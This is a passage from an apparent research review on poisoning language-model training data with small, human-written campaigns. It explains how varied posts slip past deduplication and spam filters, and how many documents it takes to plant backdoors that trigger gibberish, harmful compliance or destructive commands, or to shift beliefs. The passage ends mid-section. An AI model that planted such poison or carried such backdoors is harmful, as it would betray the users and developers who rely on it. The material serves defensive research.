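# Defending AI Training Data Against Small, Human-Written Poisoning Campaigns

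## What a low-volume, human-written poisoning campaign is

Data poisoning means placing text in a model's training data to change what the model does. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first cases to 2006, against software that learned to recognise computer worms, and 2008, against a spam filter. In the spam case, researchers trained the filter on junk mail containing many ordinary words, and it began to reject legitimate messages.

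Language models are exposed to the same trick on a larger scale, because they learn mostly from text that strangers post on the public web. A campaign is a set of contributions made by one person or group for one purpose. A low-volume, human-written campaign has at most a few thousand texts, each written separately by a person. This is a tiny share of a collection of billions of documents, but it can be enough. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) needed only 250 documents to plant a hidden behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

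### From web page to model

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, called the corpus. Many developers do not publish the details of their corpus, but *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the whole sequence with counts.

The raw material was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The Olmo developers took 104 of its snapshots, running to the end of 2024, and used a program to extract each page's text. They then used simple rules to drop pages that came from blocklisted spam or adult sites, were too short or too long, were full of symbols or repeated text, contained common spam phrases, or were not in English. This cut the collection from 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion.

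The developers then removed duplicates in three passes. They deleted exact copies, which made up 67% of what was left, and then near-copies, which made up 23% of the remainder. Finally, they looked inside pages for repeated passages of 500 bytes or more (roughly eighty English words) and cut the repeats, keeping at least one occurrence of each. About 9.7 billion documents remained. Two small classifiers sorted these by topic and quality, and the developers drew their final mixture from the result. By token count, the mixture was 76% web pages, 14% academic PDFs, 7% code from GitHub and 0.04% Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks.

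Newer pipelines look broadly similar. In *CuraWeb* (2026), removing exact duplicates cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and a blocklist for spam and adult sites then removed only about 5% more. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes adding machine-generated text to the corpus and using a language model to delete adverts, navigation bars and boilerplate line by line.

These filters all target junk and repetition. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out that such filters evaluate whole documents and were not designed to detect planted text. If someone leaves a misleading comment under a good article, whether the filters keep the comment depends mostly on the article.

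Training on this corpus is called pretraining, and it is the first and largest stage. Post-training follows and uses much less data, chosen more carefully. Developers train the model on example conversations, teach it to refuse harmful requests, and adjust it using people's ratings of its answers. The result is the assistant or agent that the public uses.

### What poisoners want

A *backdoor* is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues trained a model to write in English until the trigger appeared, and then to continue in German. Ordinary testing tends to miss backdoors because the testers do not know the trigger. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists specific words, whole sentences and even writing styles as triggers, so a trigger need not be an odd string of characters.

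*Belief poisoning* shifts what the model says about a subject for every user, without a trigger. Graf and colleagues tested this with hand-written texts that each presented the car maker Citroën as better than its rival Renault for a different reason, such as comfort on rough roads or better electric cars.

The remaining aim is *general degradation*, which makes the model worse overall. For example, people might post cake recipes with scrambled quantities, hoping that future models will give bad baking advice. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, from August 2026, describes protesters who want roughly this for every subject. NIST calls this availability poisoning and notes that ordinary performance measurements usually reveal the damage, and that the simplest version may require a large percentage of the training data. A few hundred texts are therefore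 poorly suited to general degradation. They are probably better suited to a narrow aim, either a backdoor or a belief about something on which little else has been written.

### The same claim, 250 times, written two ways

Suppose two groups each want future models to generate the claim that an invented product, the Harrow kettle, boils water faster than any other. One group produces templated content by writing a single 200-word review and posting it 250 times, changing the city, shop and kettle colour. The other group writes each of its 250 posts separately and publishes them under different names. Some are reviews, some are replies to a stranger's question, and some mention the kettle only in passing.

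To find near-copies, developers commonly estimate the Jaccard similarity of two texts. They cut each text into overlapping runs of, say, five words and compare the two sets of runs:

J(A, B) = (runs found in both texts) / (runs found in either text)

A 200-word review contains 196 five-word runs. If two copies differ in three scattered words, fifteen runs in each copy change, leaving 181 shared runs out of 211 distinct ones, a similarity of 0.86. *Olmo 3* reports using a filter on its academic PDFs that targets pairs at least 75% alike. At that setting, the filter would reduce the 250 templated reviews to one or a handful. Two of the separately written posts might share only a stray phrase, so their similarity is close to zero and the filter would keep all 250.

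That comparison assumes each text is its own web page, so it overstates how well duplicate removal works when the texts are comments. In that case the software compares the pages the comments appear on, and those differ. Graf and colleagues found that document-level duplicate removal did not change how many of their simulated comments survived. Those comments averaged under forty words, which is also too short for the Olmo developers' 500-byte rule on repeated passages. Duplicate removal is therefore dependable against templated pages but much weaker against templated comments.

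The spam-filtering rules in a training pipeline check one document at a time, and a kettle review on a respectable site breaks none of them, whichever group wrote it. The forum's own spam filter has a better chance of catching a campaign because the forum's operator can also see accounts and posting times. Graf and colleagues include tools that flag repetitive comments among the measures a website can take, along with rate limits and compulsory logins. Such a tool would easily detect posts made from the template. The separately written posts have no repeated wording, so detecting them depends on coordination signals, meaning evidence that accounts act together, such as shared timing or links.

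A human reader would see nothing odd in a single post from either group. A reader who saw two copies of the template side by side would recognize them as coordinated within seconds. A reader who saw all 250 varied posts together might wonder why so many strangers love one kettle, but no individual sentence would prove anything, and a very good kettle would attract similar posts. In practice, the posts are scattered across sites and months, so nobody sees them together.

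The second group no longer has to write its poison by hand. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) warns that people can use language models to write it at scale and with little effort. OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, describes marketing firms doing something close to this with AI agents. "Human-written" therefore mainly means that the text lacks certain signals, such as repeated wording, sudden volume, and any stylistic traces a machine may leave. A defence that works without those signals should also work on well-varied machine text, but a detector of machine text doesn't help when people do the writing.

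### Who contributes, and where

The best-known campaign by state operators, the Pravda network, is much larger than a low-volume campaign. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes it as a group of more than 190 pro-Russian websites that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to findings by the misinformation tracker NewsGuard, reported in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network writes no original content and republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The TildeOpen developers excluded the network's domains. Developers cannot do the same with a troll farm, whose paid staff post under false names on sites that developers want to keep.

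Marketers have a commercial motive. In June 2026, 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported that moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, had complained that sellers of peptides and hormone treatments were covertly posting there so that chatbots would pick the posts up. The moderators banned new posts on both subjects. Protesters also use Reddit, and *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) connects one community where they post to a false story in one search engine's AI results.

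Some contributors already have inside access to training data. Developers often buy fine-tuning data, the example conversations used in post-training, from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues note that an adversary could infiltrate these firms, and that researchers have studied the practicality of this route less than that of poisoning the open web. *Data poisoning for dummies*, an introductory post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that an employee who handles data might be motivated by espionage, ideology or a personal grudge.

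On the public web, such people can post in forums, comment sections under articles, wikis, code repositories and their own blogs. These sources differ greatly in size. In the Olmo mixture, GitHub code supplied well over a hundred times as many tokens as Wikipedia. An attacker can sometimes take over a whole site too. NIST explains that some published datasets are only lists of web addresses, so someone who buys a lapsed domain on the list can replace what later downloaders receive. A text posted on the web may still not end up in the final training corpus. The chance that it does is its inclusion probability, which depends on the site, the crawler and the filters.

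Attackers can also target post-training. NIST points out that instruction tuning and training from human feedback may both draw on large numbers of participants. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed that one ordinary user could poison a model if its developer trains on users' votes. Their simulated attacker drew varying answers from a model and upvoted the ones containing a false claim. Training on those votes then spread the claim to all users. The method planted made-up facts and false financial news, and made the model's code less secure. Filtering web text would not have stopped the attack, because it didn't use web pages.

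### Why a repeated claim does not prove poisoning

Many chatbots look up web pages when a user asks a question. This is called retrieval, and it does not change the model. NIST lists control over training data and control over the pages a system reads at runtime as separate attacker capabilities.

The crawlers for training and search are also partly separate. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect text that it may use in training, and OAI-SearchBot for ChatGPT's search results. A third agent, ChatGPT-User, may visit a page in response to a user's question. A website's owner can allow the search crawler and block the training crawler. If the owner allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes, so the same forum post can end up in both the training data and the search results.

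Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* shows how easily training-data poisoning is confused with planting false pages for chatbots to retrieve. It quotes a reporter who spent twenty minutes writing a page of lies on a personal website about tech journalists and competitive hot-dog eating, ranking themselves number one. Leading chatbots were repeating the story in less than 24 hours. That speed suggests they retrieved the page rather than learned it in training, which usually takes much longer to reflect new web content. The web data used to train Olmo 3 ended almost a year before the model's technical report appeared, and the gap for JoyAI-LLM Flash was about six months.

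The distinction also affects how much effort a campaign requires. A chatbot that searches the web can be misled by a single page if few others cover the subject. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes concern that hostile states may be targeting these thinly covered subjects, known as "data voids". *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence in a small analysis that Russian actors had manipulated chatbots by flooding the web. It argues that a shortage of credible pages can explain why a chatbot cites a Kremlin-linked site.

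Asking again with retrieval switched off is a more informative check. If the claim disappears, the chatbot was probably reading it from a page. If it persists, the model may have learned it, but that doesn't show that anyone planted it, since models also pick up honest mistakes and invent things. A search provider can fix a retrieval problem by dropping the bad page from its index, but Graf and colleagues warn that undoing poisoned pretraining may mean training the model again from scratch.

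### How researchers keep score

Attack success rate is the share of test prompts on which the poisoned behaviour appears. For the language-switching backdoor, it is the percentage of prompts containing the trigger that the model continues in German. For belief poisoning, the rate needs to be compared with a clean model's, because a clean model will also favour Citroën some of the time.

Detectors have their own measures, which are easiest to explain with an example. Suppose 250 of a million forum posts are poisoned, and a filter flags 1,200 posts, 200 of which are poisoned.

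- *Recall* is the share of the poisoned posts that the filter catches: 200 of 250, or 80%.
- *Precision* is the share of the flagged posts that really are poisoned: 200 of 1,200, or about 17%.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of innocent posts that the filter flags by mistake: 1,000 of 999,750, or about 0.1%.

Even with a false positive rate of only 0.1%, five of every six posts that this filter flags are innocent, because innocent posts outnumber poisoned ones by about four thousand to one.

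## Training experiments on how many poisoned documents change a model

Researchers used to describe poison mostly as a percentage of the training data. If an attacker has to control a fixed percentage of a corpus, such as 0.1%, a developer makes the attack harder by collecting more text. A model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) might learn from 260 billion tokens. One tenth of a percent of that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used, far more than a small group could write by hand. If the attacker needs a fixed number of documents instead, extra text gives the developer no protection. It may even help the attacker, because a bigger crawl takes in more places where anyone can post.

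### Poison as a percentage

Some early results are consistent with either unit. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) poisoned fine-tuning data to make a model treat any text that mentioned a chosen name, usually "James Bond", as positive. They fine-tuned models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters on ten datasets of about 500 examples each, and put between 20 and 400 poisoned examples into five of those datasets. With 100 poisoned examples, all correctly labelled, a model mistook 55.6% of negative texts that mentioned the name for positive ones. The figure was 71.6% with 200 examples and 77.6% with 400. With 100 falsely labelled examples, it was 92.8%.

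The hundred poisoned examples made up about 2% of the training set, and the models went through that set ten times. When training stopped after two passes, the falsely labelled poison worked only 21.4% of the time, so much of its effect came from repeated exposure. Poison also did more damage when it was spread across more tasks. In a more ambitious attack, meant to ruin the model's output on any task whenever the trigger appeared, Wan and colleagues kept the number of poisoned examples at 756 and varied how many training tasks contained them. With all 756 in two tasks, scores on triggered inputs fell by 10.6 points, hardly more than the 8.1 points a clean model lost. Spread across 36 tasks, the same examples lowered scores by at least 42.9 points.

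In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned a fixed percentage of the pretraining data. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of which were poisoned, and then gave every model ordinary post-training. Three of their attacks used a trigger to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its confidential instructions, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth, belief poisoning, used no trigger.

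After post-training, the gibberish trigger still worked on up to 100% of prompts. Models with more than a billion parameters still leaked their instructions, and the planted beliefs persisted. Safety training overwrote the harmful-requests backdoor, although the trigger still made those models less coherent.

Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could realistically poison 0.1% of the training data. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of their source corpus, and earlier work had estimated that someone could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia just before a public snapshot, so such an attack could reach about 0.27% of the corpus. Wikipedia's share of the newer Olmo 3 mixture is much smaller, and the same attack would reach only about 0.003% of it.

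They also tried smaller doses, though only for the gibberish attack. It clearly survived post-training when 0.001% of the training tokens, or one million, were poisoned, but not at 0.0001%. This still doesn't show whether the percentage or the number of poisoned tokens mattered, because every model trained on 100 billion tokens and the two always changed together. Separating them would require varying the amount of clean text while keeping the number of poisoned tokens fixed.

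### Two hundred and fifty documents

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model out of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount. For each of these eight set-ups, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data, and they ran each combination three times with different random seeds, producing 72 models in total.

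The researchers borrowed the gibberish backdoor from Zhang and colleagues. Each poisoned document opened with a passage from an ordinary document, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, explains that this behaviour is easy to measure immediately after pretraining. Many other backdoors, such as one that produces insecure code, show up reliably only after further training.

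The measure was perplexity, which captures how hard a text is to predict:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(tᵢ) )

n is the number of tokens, and p(tᵢ) is the probability that a language model assigns to token i given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the average token was about as hard to predict as a draw from 20 equally likely options. Random tokens have a much higher perplexity. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then compared the average perplexity of the two sets of continuations. The text is visibly broken once perplexity has risen by 50.

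The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack was no weaker on the larger model, even though the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller.

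Charts that Anthropic published show that the backdoor formed abruptly. The two largest models behaved normally until they had seen roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents. By 200 to 300 documents, the perplexity of their triggered text had reached 450 to 600. In the 600-million-parameter model, the jump came later, after about 150 to 250 documents. Halving or doubling the normal amount of clean text barely changed when it happened, which is probably the best evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters rather than their percentage of the training data. The earlier jump in the two largest models also suggests that larger models need slightly fewer exposures, if anything.

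The next dose tested after 100 documents was 250, so the threshold could lie anywhere between them, and 150 documents might have been enough for the larger models. "Near-constant" also allows for some variation. With 250 documents, the perplexity of the smallest model rose by only about 240, while the others ended roughly 400 to 500 higher.

The older and newer results agree quite well when measured in tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that a million tokens of gibberish poison worked and 100,000 did not clearly work. Souly and colleagues found that 420,000 tokens worked and about 168,000 failed. The match is rough because the documents differed in length and Zhang and colleagues measured after post-training, but the older results can be explained without assuming that poison must make up a fixed percentage of the training data.

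It's less clear that documents are the right thing to count. Anthropic points out that an attacker who could guarantee one poisoned page in the corpus could always make that page longer, which suggests that the number of tokens matters too. The right thing to count could also be how many times the model updates its parameters on poisoned text, as some of the follow-up experiments suggest.

### Other backdoors need other numbers

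Souly and colleagues tested the English-to-German backdoor on Pythia 6.9B, an open model whose developers released its intermediate checkpoints. They resumed training from the halfway point with poison rates between 0.1% and 5%. After the same number of poisoned samples, the backdoor worked about equally well at every rate, even though models with lower rates had also been trained on more clean text.

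The number of poisoned samples needed did depend on how concentrated they were in each batch, the group of texts that a model processes together before updating its parameters. The model needed more poisoned samples in total when they made up half of a batch than when they made up a tenth. Souly and colleagues suspect that a backdoor requires a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, so crowding many samples into one batch wastes them. If so, a campaign scattered thinly across the web uses its texts about as efficiently as possible, because two of them would rarely appear in the same batch.

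The German backdoor took about 4,000 poisoned samples (four batches of 1,024 sequences each) in a test that used batches made entirely of poison. Concentrating poison this way is inefficient, so fewer samples would probably be enough if they were scattered across more batches. Still, the finding is that each behaviour needs its own roughly fixed number of poisoned samples, and that number may be well above 250.

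Fine-tuning shows the same pattern with smaller numbers. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They also planted the language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

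In the formulas they fitted to these runs, the required number of poisoned examples grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, which is very slow growth. They caution that many other formulas would fit about as well. Ordinary training settings mattered more than the hundredfold increase in data. When they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a sixteenth, the number of examples needed to pass 80% rose from 20 to 90.

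Harder behaviours seem to need more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) ran 161 fine-tuning experiments on a 4-billion-parameter agent. They found that whether a hidden harmful action took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples, and no attack worked with fewer than 750, even when poison made up 49% of the data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that 2,500 poisoned pretraining documents were too few for a complex agent backdoor, which fired on at most 1.4% of prompts after post-training.

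For general degradation, a percentage is still the natural unit. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched pairs of clean and poisoned models and measured how much worse the poisoned ones predicted clean text:

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1 ≈ C × εᵃ

Here ε is the poison rate, and C and a are fitted constants whose values change with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues prove that if a model's loss responded smoothly to small amounts of poison, the damage would generally grow with the square of the rate, so halving the rate would cut the damage to a quarter. The exponent they measured was not a whole number, which they attribute to the rare examples that carry much of the information in language data. A defender needs to know only that damage rises with the poison rate,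 so a few hundred scrambled cake recipes do less harm as the corpus grows.

### How long a backdoor lasts

Backdoors fade when training continues on clean text. Souly and colleagues trained their poisoned Pythia models for at least 1,700 more steps without poison, and the language switch weakened slowly. How quickly it faded depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they couldn't explain why. In one run the decline was roughly logarithmic, with most of it coming early. In the Llama experiments, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples brought the attack success rate close to zero.

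It probably matters when in training a model sees the poisoned documents. The main experiment can't show how much, because it spread them evenly throughout training, so later ones kept reinforcing what the model had learned from earlier ones.

Souly and colleagues also simulated safety training by teaching poisoned models to answer German questions in English. A hundred such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and almost to zero in Pythia. This was an easy case for the defender because the training targeted the exact behaviour that the poison had planted, which a developer can't do without knowing what the backdoor does.

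They did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training, and they call this an open question. The best evidence still comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose backdoor for producing gibberish survived post-training, while their backdoor for complying with harmful requests did not. It's also unknown whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for models larger than 13 billion parameters.

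### Shifting a belief

People who write poisoned documents by hand, such as troll farm workers, are more likely to argue for something than to type random tokens. There is less evidence on how many documents of this kind it takes to change a model.

Zhang and colleagues planted preferences in 100 comparisons. Half were between products, such as HP and Epson printers, and half involved false factual claims, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 50 questions with answers for each comparison, 40 for training and 10 held back for testing. After post-training, the poisoned models favoured the planted side more often than clean models did. But Zhang and colleagues tested this only at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or 100 million tokens. If all 100 comparisons shared those tokens, each short text must have appeared hundreds of times.

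In July 2026, Graf and colleagues tested smaller amounts of poisoned data. They reused three of the product comparisons: Citroën against Renault, Boeing against Airbus, and Pfizer against Moderna. For each comparison, they wrote 60 question-and-answer pairs and put 40 into the training data. An appendix describes 20 variants per comparison, each fitting three formats, so there may be fewer than 40 distinct arguments. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, with 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens poisoned.

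The researchers scored each model on questions it had not seen, checking whether it gave a higher probability to the answer favouring Citroën or to the same answer with the names swapped. A clean model picked the promoted company a little over half the time. At 1.3 billion parameters and a poison rate of 0.001%, the score rose from 52.5% to 63.7%, a shift of 11.2 points. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the shift fell to 2.3 points.

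The dose in tokens is the poison rate multiplied by the size of the corpus. The table lists the ten smallest doses in order, with each shift measured against a clean model of the same size.

| Poisoned tokens | Model size | Poison rate | Shift after pretraining (points) | Shift after fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65M | 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 60,000 | 150M | 0.001% | +4.7 | +3.1 |
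| 104,000 | 260M | 0.001% | +6.5 | +4.2 |
| 260,000 | 65M | 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 284,000 | 709M | 0.001% | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 520,000 | 1.3B | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 600,000 | 150M | 0.01% | +16.0 | +5.3 |
| 1,040,000 | 260M | 0.01% | +15.1 | +2.9 |
| 2,600,000 | 65M | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 2,836,000 | 709M | 0.01% | +17.6 | +2.7 |

The shift after pretraining rises almost steadily with the number of poisoned tokens, regardless of model size, and levels off at roughly 20 points at larger doses. The poisoned percentage of the training data predicts the shift much less well. At 0.001%, the shift ranges from 3.0 to 11.2 points. Model size changes along with the dose in many of these rows, so this is not a clean test, but belief poisoning also seems to depend more on the amount of poison than on its share.

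The 520,000 poisoned tokens in the largest model's training data are close to the 420,000 in the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues, but they were split into many more, much shorter insertions. The texts that Graf and colleagues wrote average 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, so 520,000 tokens means about 10,000 insertions. There were only 40 texts, so each must have appeared about 260 times.

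After fine-tuning, the small models kept a fair part of the shift and the large ones lost most of it. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the remaining shift was 2.3 points at the lowest poisoning rate, 3.3 at the middle rate and 2.6 at the highest, so a hundred times more poison made no visible difference. Each score averages only 20 test questions for each of three comparisons, so shifts of this size could be noise. Graf and colleagues also compared the probabilities of ready-made answers, and a small change in those probabilities might never alter what a user reads.

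The format of the text also mattered, at least at the 0.1% rate, where Graf and colleagues made their only comparison of formats. Some texts looked like a chat transcript, some had "Q" and "A" labels, and some had no labels. After pretraining, all three formats moved the largest model by 18 to 19 points. After fine-tuning, 2.6 points of that shift remained with the transcript format, 2.2 with the question-and-answer format, and none with the unlabelled text. Unlabelled text is the closest to what people write in comment sections, so on this evidence ordinary post-training may remove much of the effect of a human-written campaign. However, the models were small, and three pairs of rival companies are a narrow sample of beliefs.

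The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues (2025) injected medical misinformation amounting to 0.001% of a training dataset. Harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, but scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, so those benchmarks alone would not have revealed the poisoning. Alber and colleagues also built a check that compares a model's answers with a structured collection of biomedical facts. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers with a precision of 81.3%. This kind of check needs a trusted body of facts, which does not exist for questions such as whether Citroën makes better cars than Renault.

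### Why a rare trigger may need fewer texts

A made-up trigger has no other meaning, and gibberish follows it every time it appears in the training data. Clean text does not contradict that pattern, however much of it there is. But a web corpus already contains many opinions about Citroën's cars. Planted praise has to compete with those opinions, and a larger corpus contains more of them.

Moritz Hardt and colleagues proved a version of this in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023), which studies groups of people who coordinate their data to steer a company's model. Suppose that a group supplies a fraction α of the training examples. Each member adds the same signal to their input, such as an unusual word, and pairs it with the same target answer. Two facts about everyone else's data then matter. One is ξ, the fraction of it that already carries the signal. The other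 is Δ, the largest margin by which examples carrying the signal favour a rival answer over the target. For a learner that always picks the commonest answer in its training data, the group's success rate S satisfies

S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × Δ × ξ

To prove this, let x be any input that carries the signal, P\*(x) how common it is in the group's data, and P₀(x) how common it is in everyone else's. The group contributes α × P\*(x) in votes for the target, and the other data favours a rival by at most (1 − α) × P₀(x) × Δ. The learner picks the target whenever the group's votes exceed that margin. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can exceed a multiple of its average, the group loses on at most a fraction ((1 − α)/α) × Δ × ξ of inputs.

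The bound is easier to read with counts in place of fractions. If there are k planted examples and m ordinary examples that carry the same signal, it becomes

S ≥ 1 − Δ × m/k

The bound does not depend directly on the size of the corpus. With an invented trigger, m is zero and the bound guarantees success regardless of the amount of clean text. With 250 planted texts, it guarantees at least 90% success against 25 ordinary texts that all disagree with them, but guarantees nothing against 250 such texts. For a common subject, m grows with the corpus, so the attacker must plant more texts to maintain the same share of the text about that subject.

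On this account, the invented Harrow kettle is nearly as easy a target as an invented trigger, because nobody else has written about it. The same 250 posts about a famous brand would compete with thousands of genuine reviews. A few planted texts can still change the model's answer if existing opinion is evenly split, because Δ is then close to zero, but where nearly everyone agrees, as with the height of Everest, the attacker has to plant more texts than there are genuine ones.

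The bound describes an idealised classifier, and a language model is much messier. Meeting the bound's condition guarantees that an attack succeeds, but an attack that doesn't meet it may still work. More importantly, the bound does not account for how many examples a real model needs before it learns anything. If m is zero, a single planted text is enough under the bound, yet 100 documents failed in the gibberish experiment. A real attacker probably needs enough exposures both for the model to learn the pattern at all and to outweigh whatever contradicts it.

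The experiments offer only mixed support for the second condition. Wan and colleagues made models treat the phrase "this talentless actor" as positive, contrary to what the models had learned in pretraining. The phrase was presumably rare in the fine-tuning data, though, so little there contradicted the poison. The results of Graf and colleagues fit the condition less well. In their 65-million-parameter model, 260,000 poisoned tokens produced a shift of 9.5 points. In their 709-million-parameter model, about the same number produced a shift of 11.1 points, even though the corpus was eleven times larger and must have held far more genuine text about the same companies.

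Larger models may learn more from each text, which would hide the effect of the competition. Or there may have been little competition. The clean models scored between 52% and 55%, so the poisoned documents had almost no existing preference to overcome, and Δ was probably small. A proper test would plant a claim that most existing text contradicts, in corpora of several sizes. Zhang and colleagues planted such claims, but only at one dose and in a corpus of one size.

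### No test yet with many separately written texts

No experiment found so far, including these, reproduces the campaign in question. Such an experiment would train a model on hundreds or thousands of distinct texts that people wrote separately to promote the same claim or set off the same backdoor.

Souly and colleagues used distinct documents, but a program made them by adding random tokens to the openings of other texts. Their German backdoor relied on machine translation. Zhang and colleagues used up to 4,000 different texts on beliefs, but GPT-4o wrote them all, and there were only 40 for each comparison. Graf and colleagues wrote their documents by hand, then repeated them hundreds of times. Wan and colleagues probably came closest to using many distinct, human-written documents, because they took up to 400 different texts from existing datasets and swapped in the trigger name. But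 they worked on fine-tuning, where 400 examples made up several percent of the data.

The doses give a sense of how much text a campaign would have to write. Matching the 520,000-token dose given to Graf and colleagues' largest model would take about 10,000 comments of average length, which is beyond a low-volume campaign. It would take only about 2,000 posts of 200 words, which a small paid team could write. The 250 kettle posts would come to roughly 67,000 tokens, a dose at which the smaller models shifted by about five points before fine-tuning. These estimates assume that every post reaches the corpus, which most will not, and that a separately written text has as much effect as a repeated one.

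## Experiments on whether varied wording weakens or strengthens poison

When researchers hold the amount of poison fixed, varying its wording usually makes it stronger. The experiments so far therefore give defenders little reason to expect that a group will weaken its poison by rewording posts to escape duplicate removal. That would happen if models learned mainly from exact repetition, so that 250 different posts had less effect on a model than 250 copies of one post.

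### Repeating a fact or varying it

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) directly compared repetition with varied examples, though it studied teaching models new facts, with no attacker involved. It fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on twenty invented facts, one after another, using either a repeated statement or varied examples for each fact. It then tested the models on the first nineteen facts, including with questions that paraphrased a fact or required the model to apply it. Models trained on repeated statements answered 2.9% of these questions correctly, against 36.8% for models trained on varied examples.

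Much of that gap concerns forgetting, because each new fact tends to overwrite earlier ones. Planted text is subject to the same forgetting, since the model is trained on a great deal of other text afterwards. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) found that models more quickly lost the ability to generalise from a fact when they had learned it from duplicated texts.

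The benefit of variety may run out quickly. *Train in Vain* (2026) describes poison that dataset owners can add to their code to damage models trained on it without permission. With 10% of the data poisoned, using several templates instead of one generally did more damage, but the gain levelled off at around three. Damaging a code model is very different from changing a model's beliefs, but a campaign might still get most of the extra strength from a little variety, with any more serving only to avoid detection.

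### Which poisoned examples work together

Researchers who test a backdoor usually fix the number of poisoned examples and pick them at random. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, measured how much the choice of examples matters. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with one of three backdoors. In the first, a date made the model refuse harmless requests. In the second, a date made it output a destructive command, and in the third, a passphrase made it agree to harmful requests. For each backdoor, every poisoned example had the same trigger and response, so only the user's request varied.

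There were 800 or 900 candidate requests. Nine requests can be chosen from 900 in about 10²¹ ways, too many to try. Muhamed and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model on many sets, trained a small program to predict a set's strength from its text, and used it to rank far more sets than they could test. They then fine-tuned the model on each shortlisted set and kept the best one. They estimate that such a search costs roughly $75 to $150 in cloud computing.

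| Backdoor | Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Average random set | Chosen set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 4 | 200 | 4% | 72% |
| Destructive command | 5 | 100 | 39% | 92% |
| Harmful compliance | 2 | 100 | 28% | 67% |
| Refusal | 9 | 900 | 20% | 80% |
| Destructive command | 9 | 900 | 29% | 69% |
| Harmful compliance | 5 | 1,000 | 34% | 58% |

Across individual sets of the same size, success ranged from 3% to 80%. The number of poisoned examples is therefore a poor predictor of an attack's strength without knowing which examples they are.

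The reason is that examples interact. Muhamed and colleagues write the strength of a set S as

R(S) = R₀ + Σ aᵢzᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + …

Here R₀ is a constant, and zᵢ is 1 if example i is in the set and 0 if it isn't. The number aᵢ is what example i contributes by itself, and bᵢⱼ is the extra effect of having i and j together, which is negative if the two examples are redundant and positive if they complement each other.

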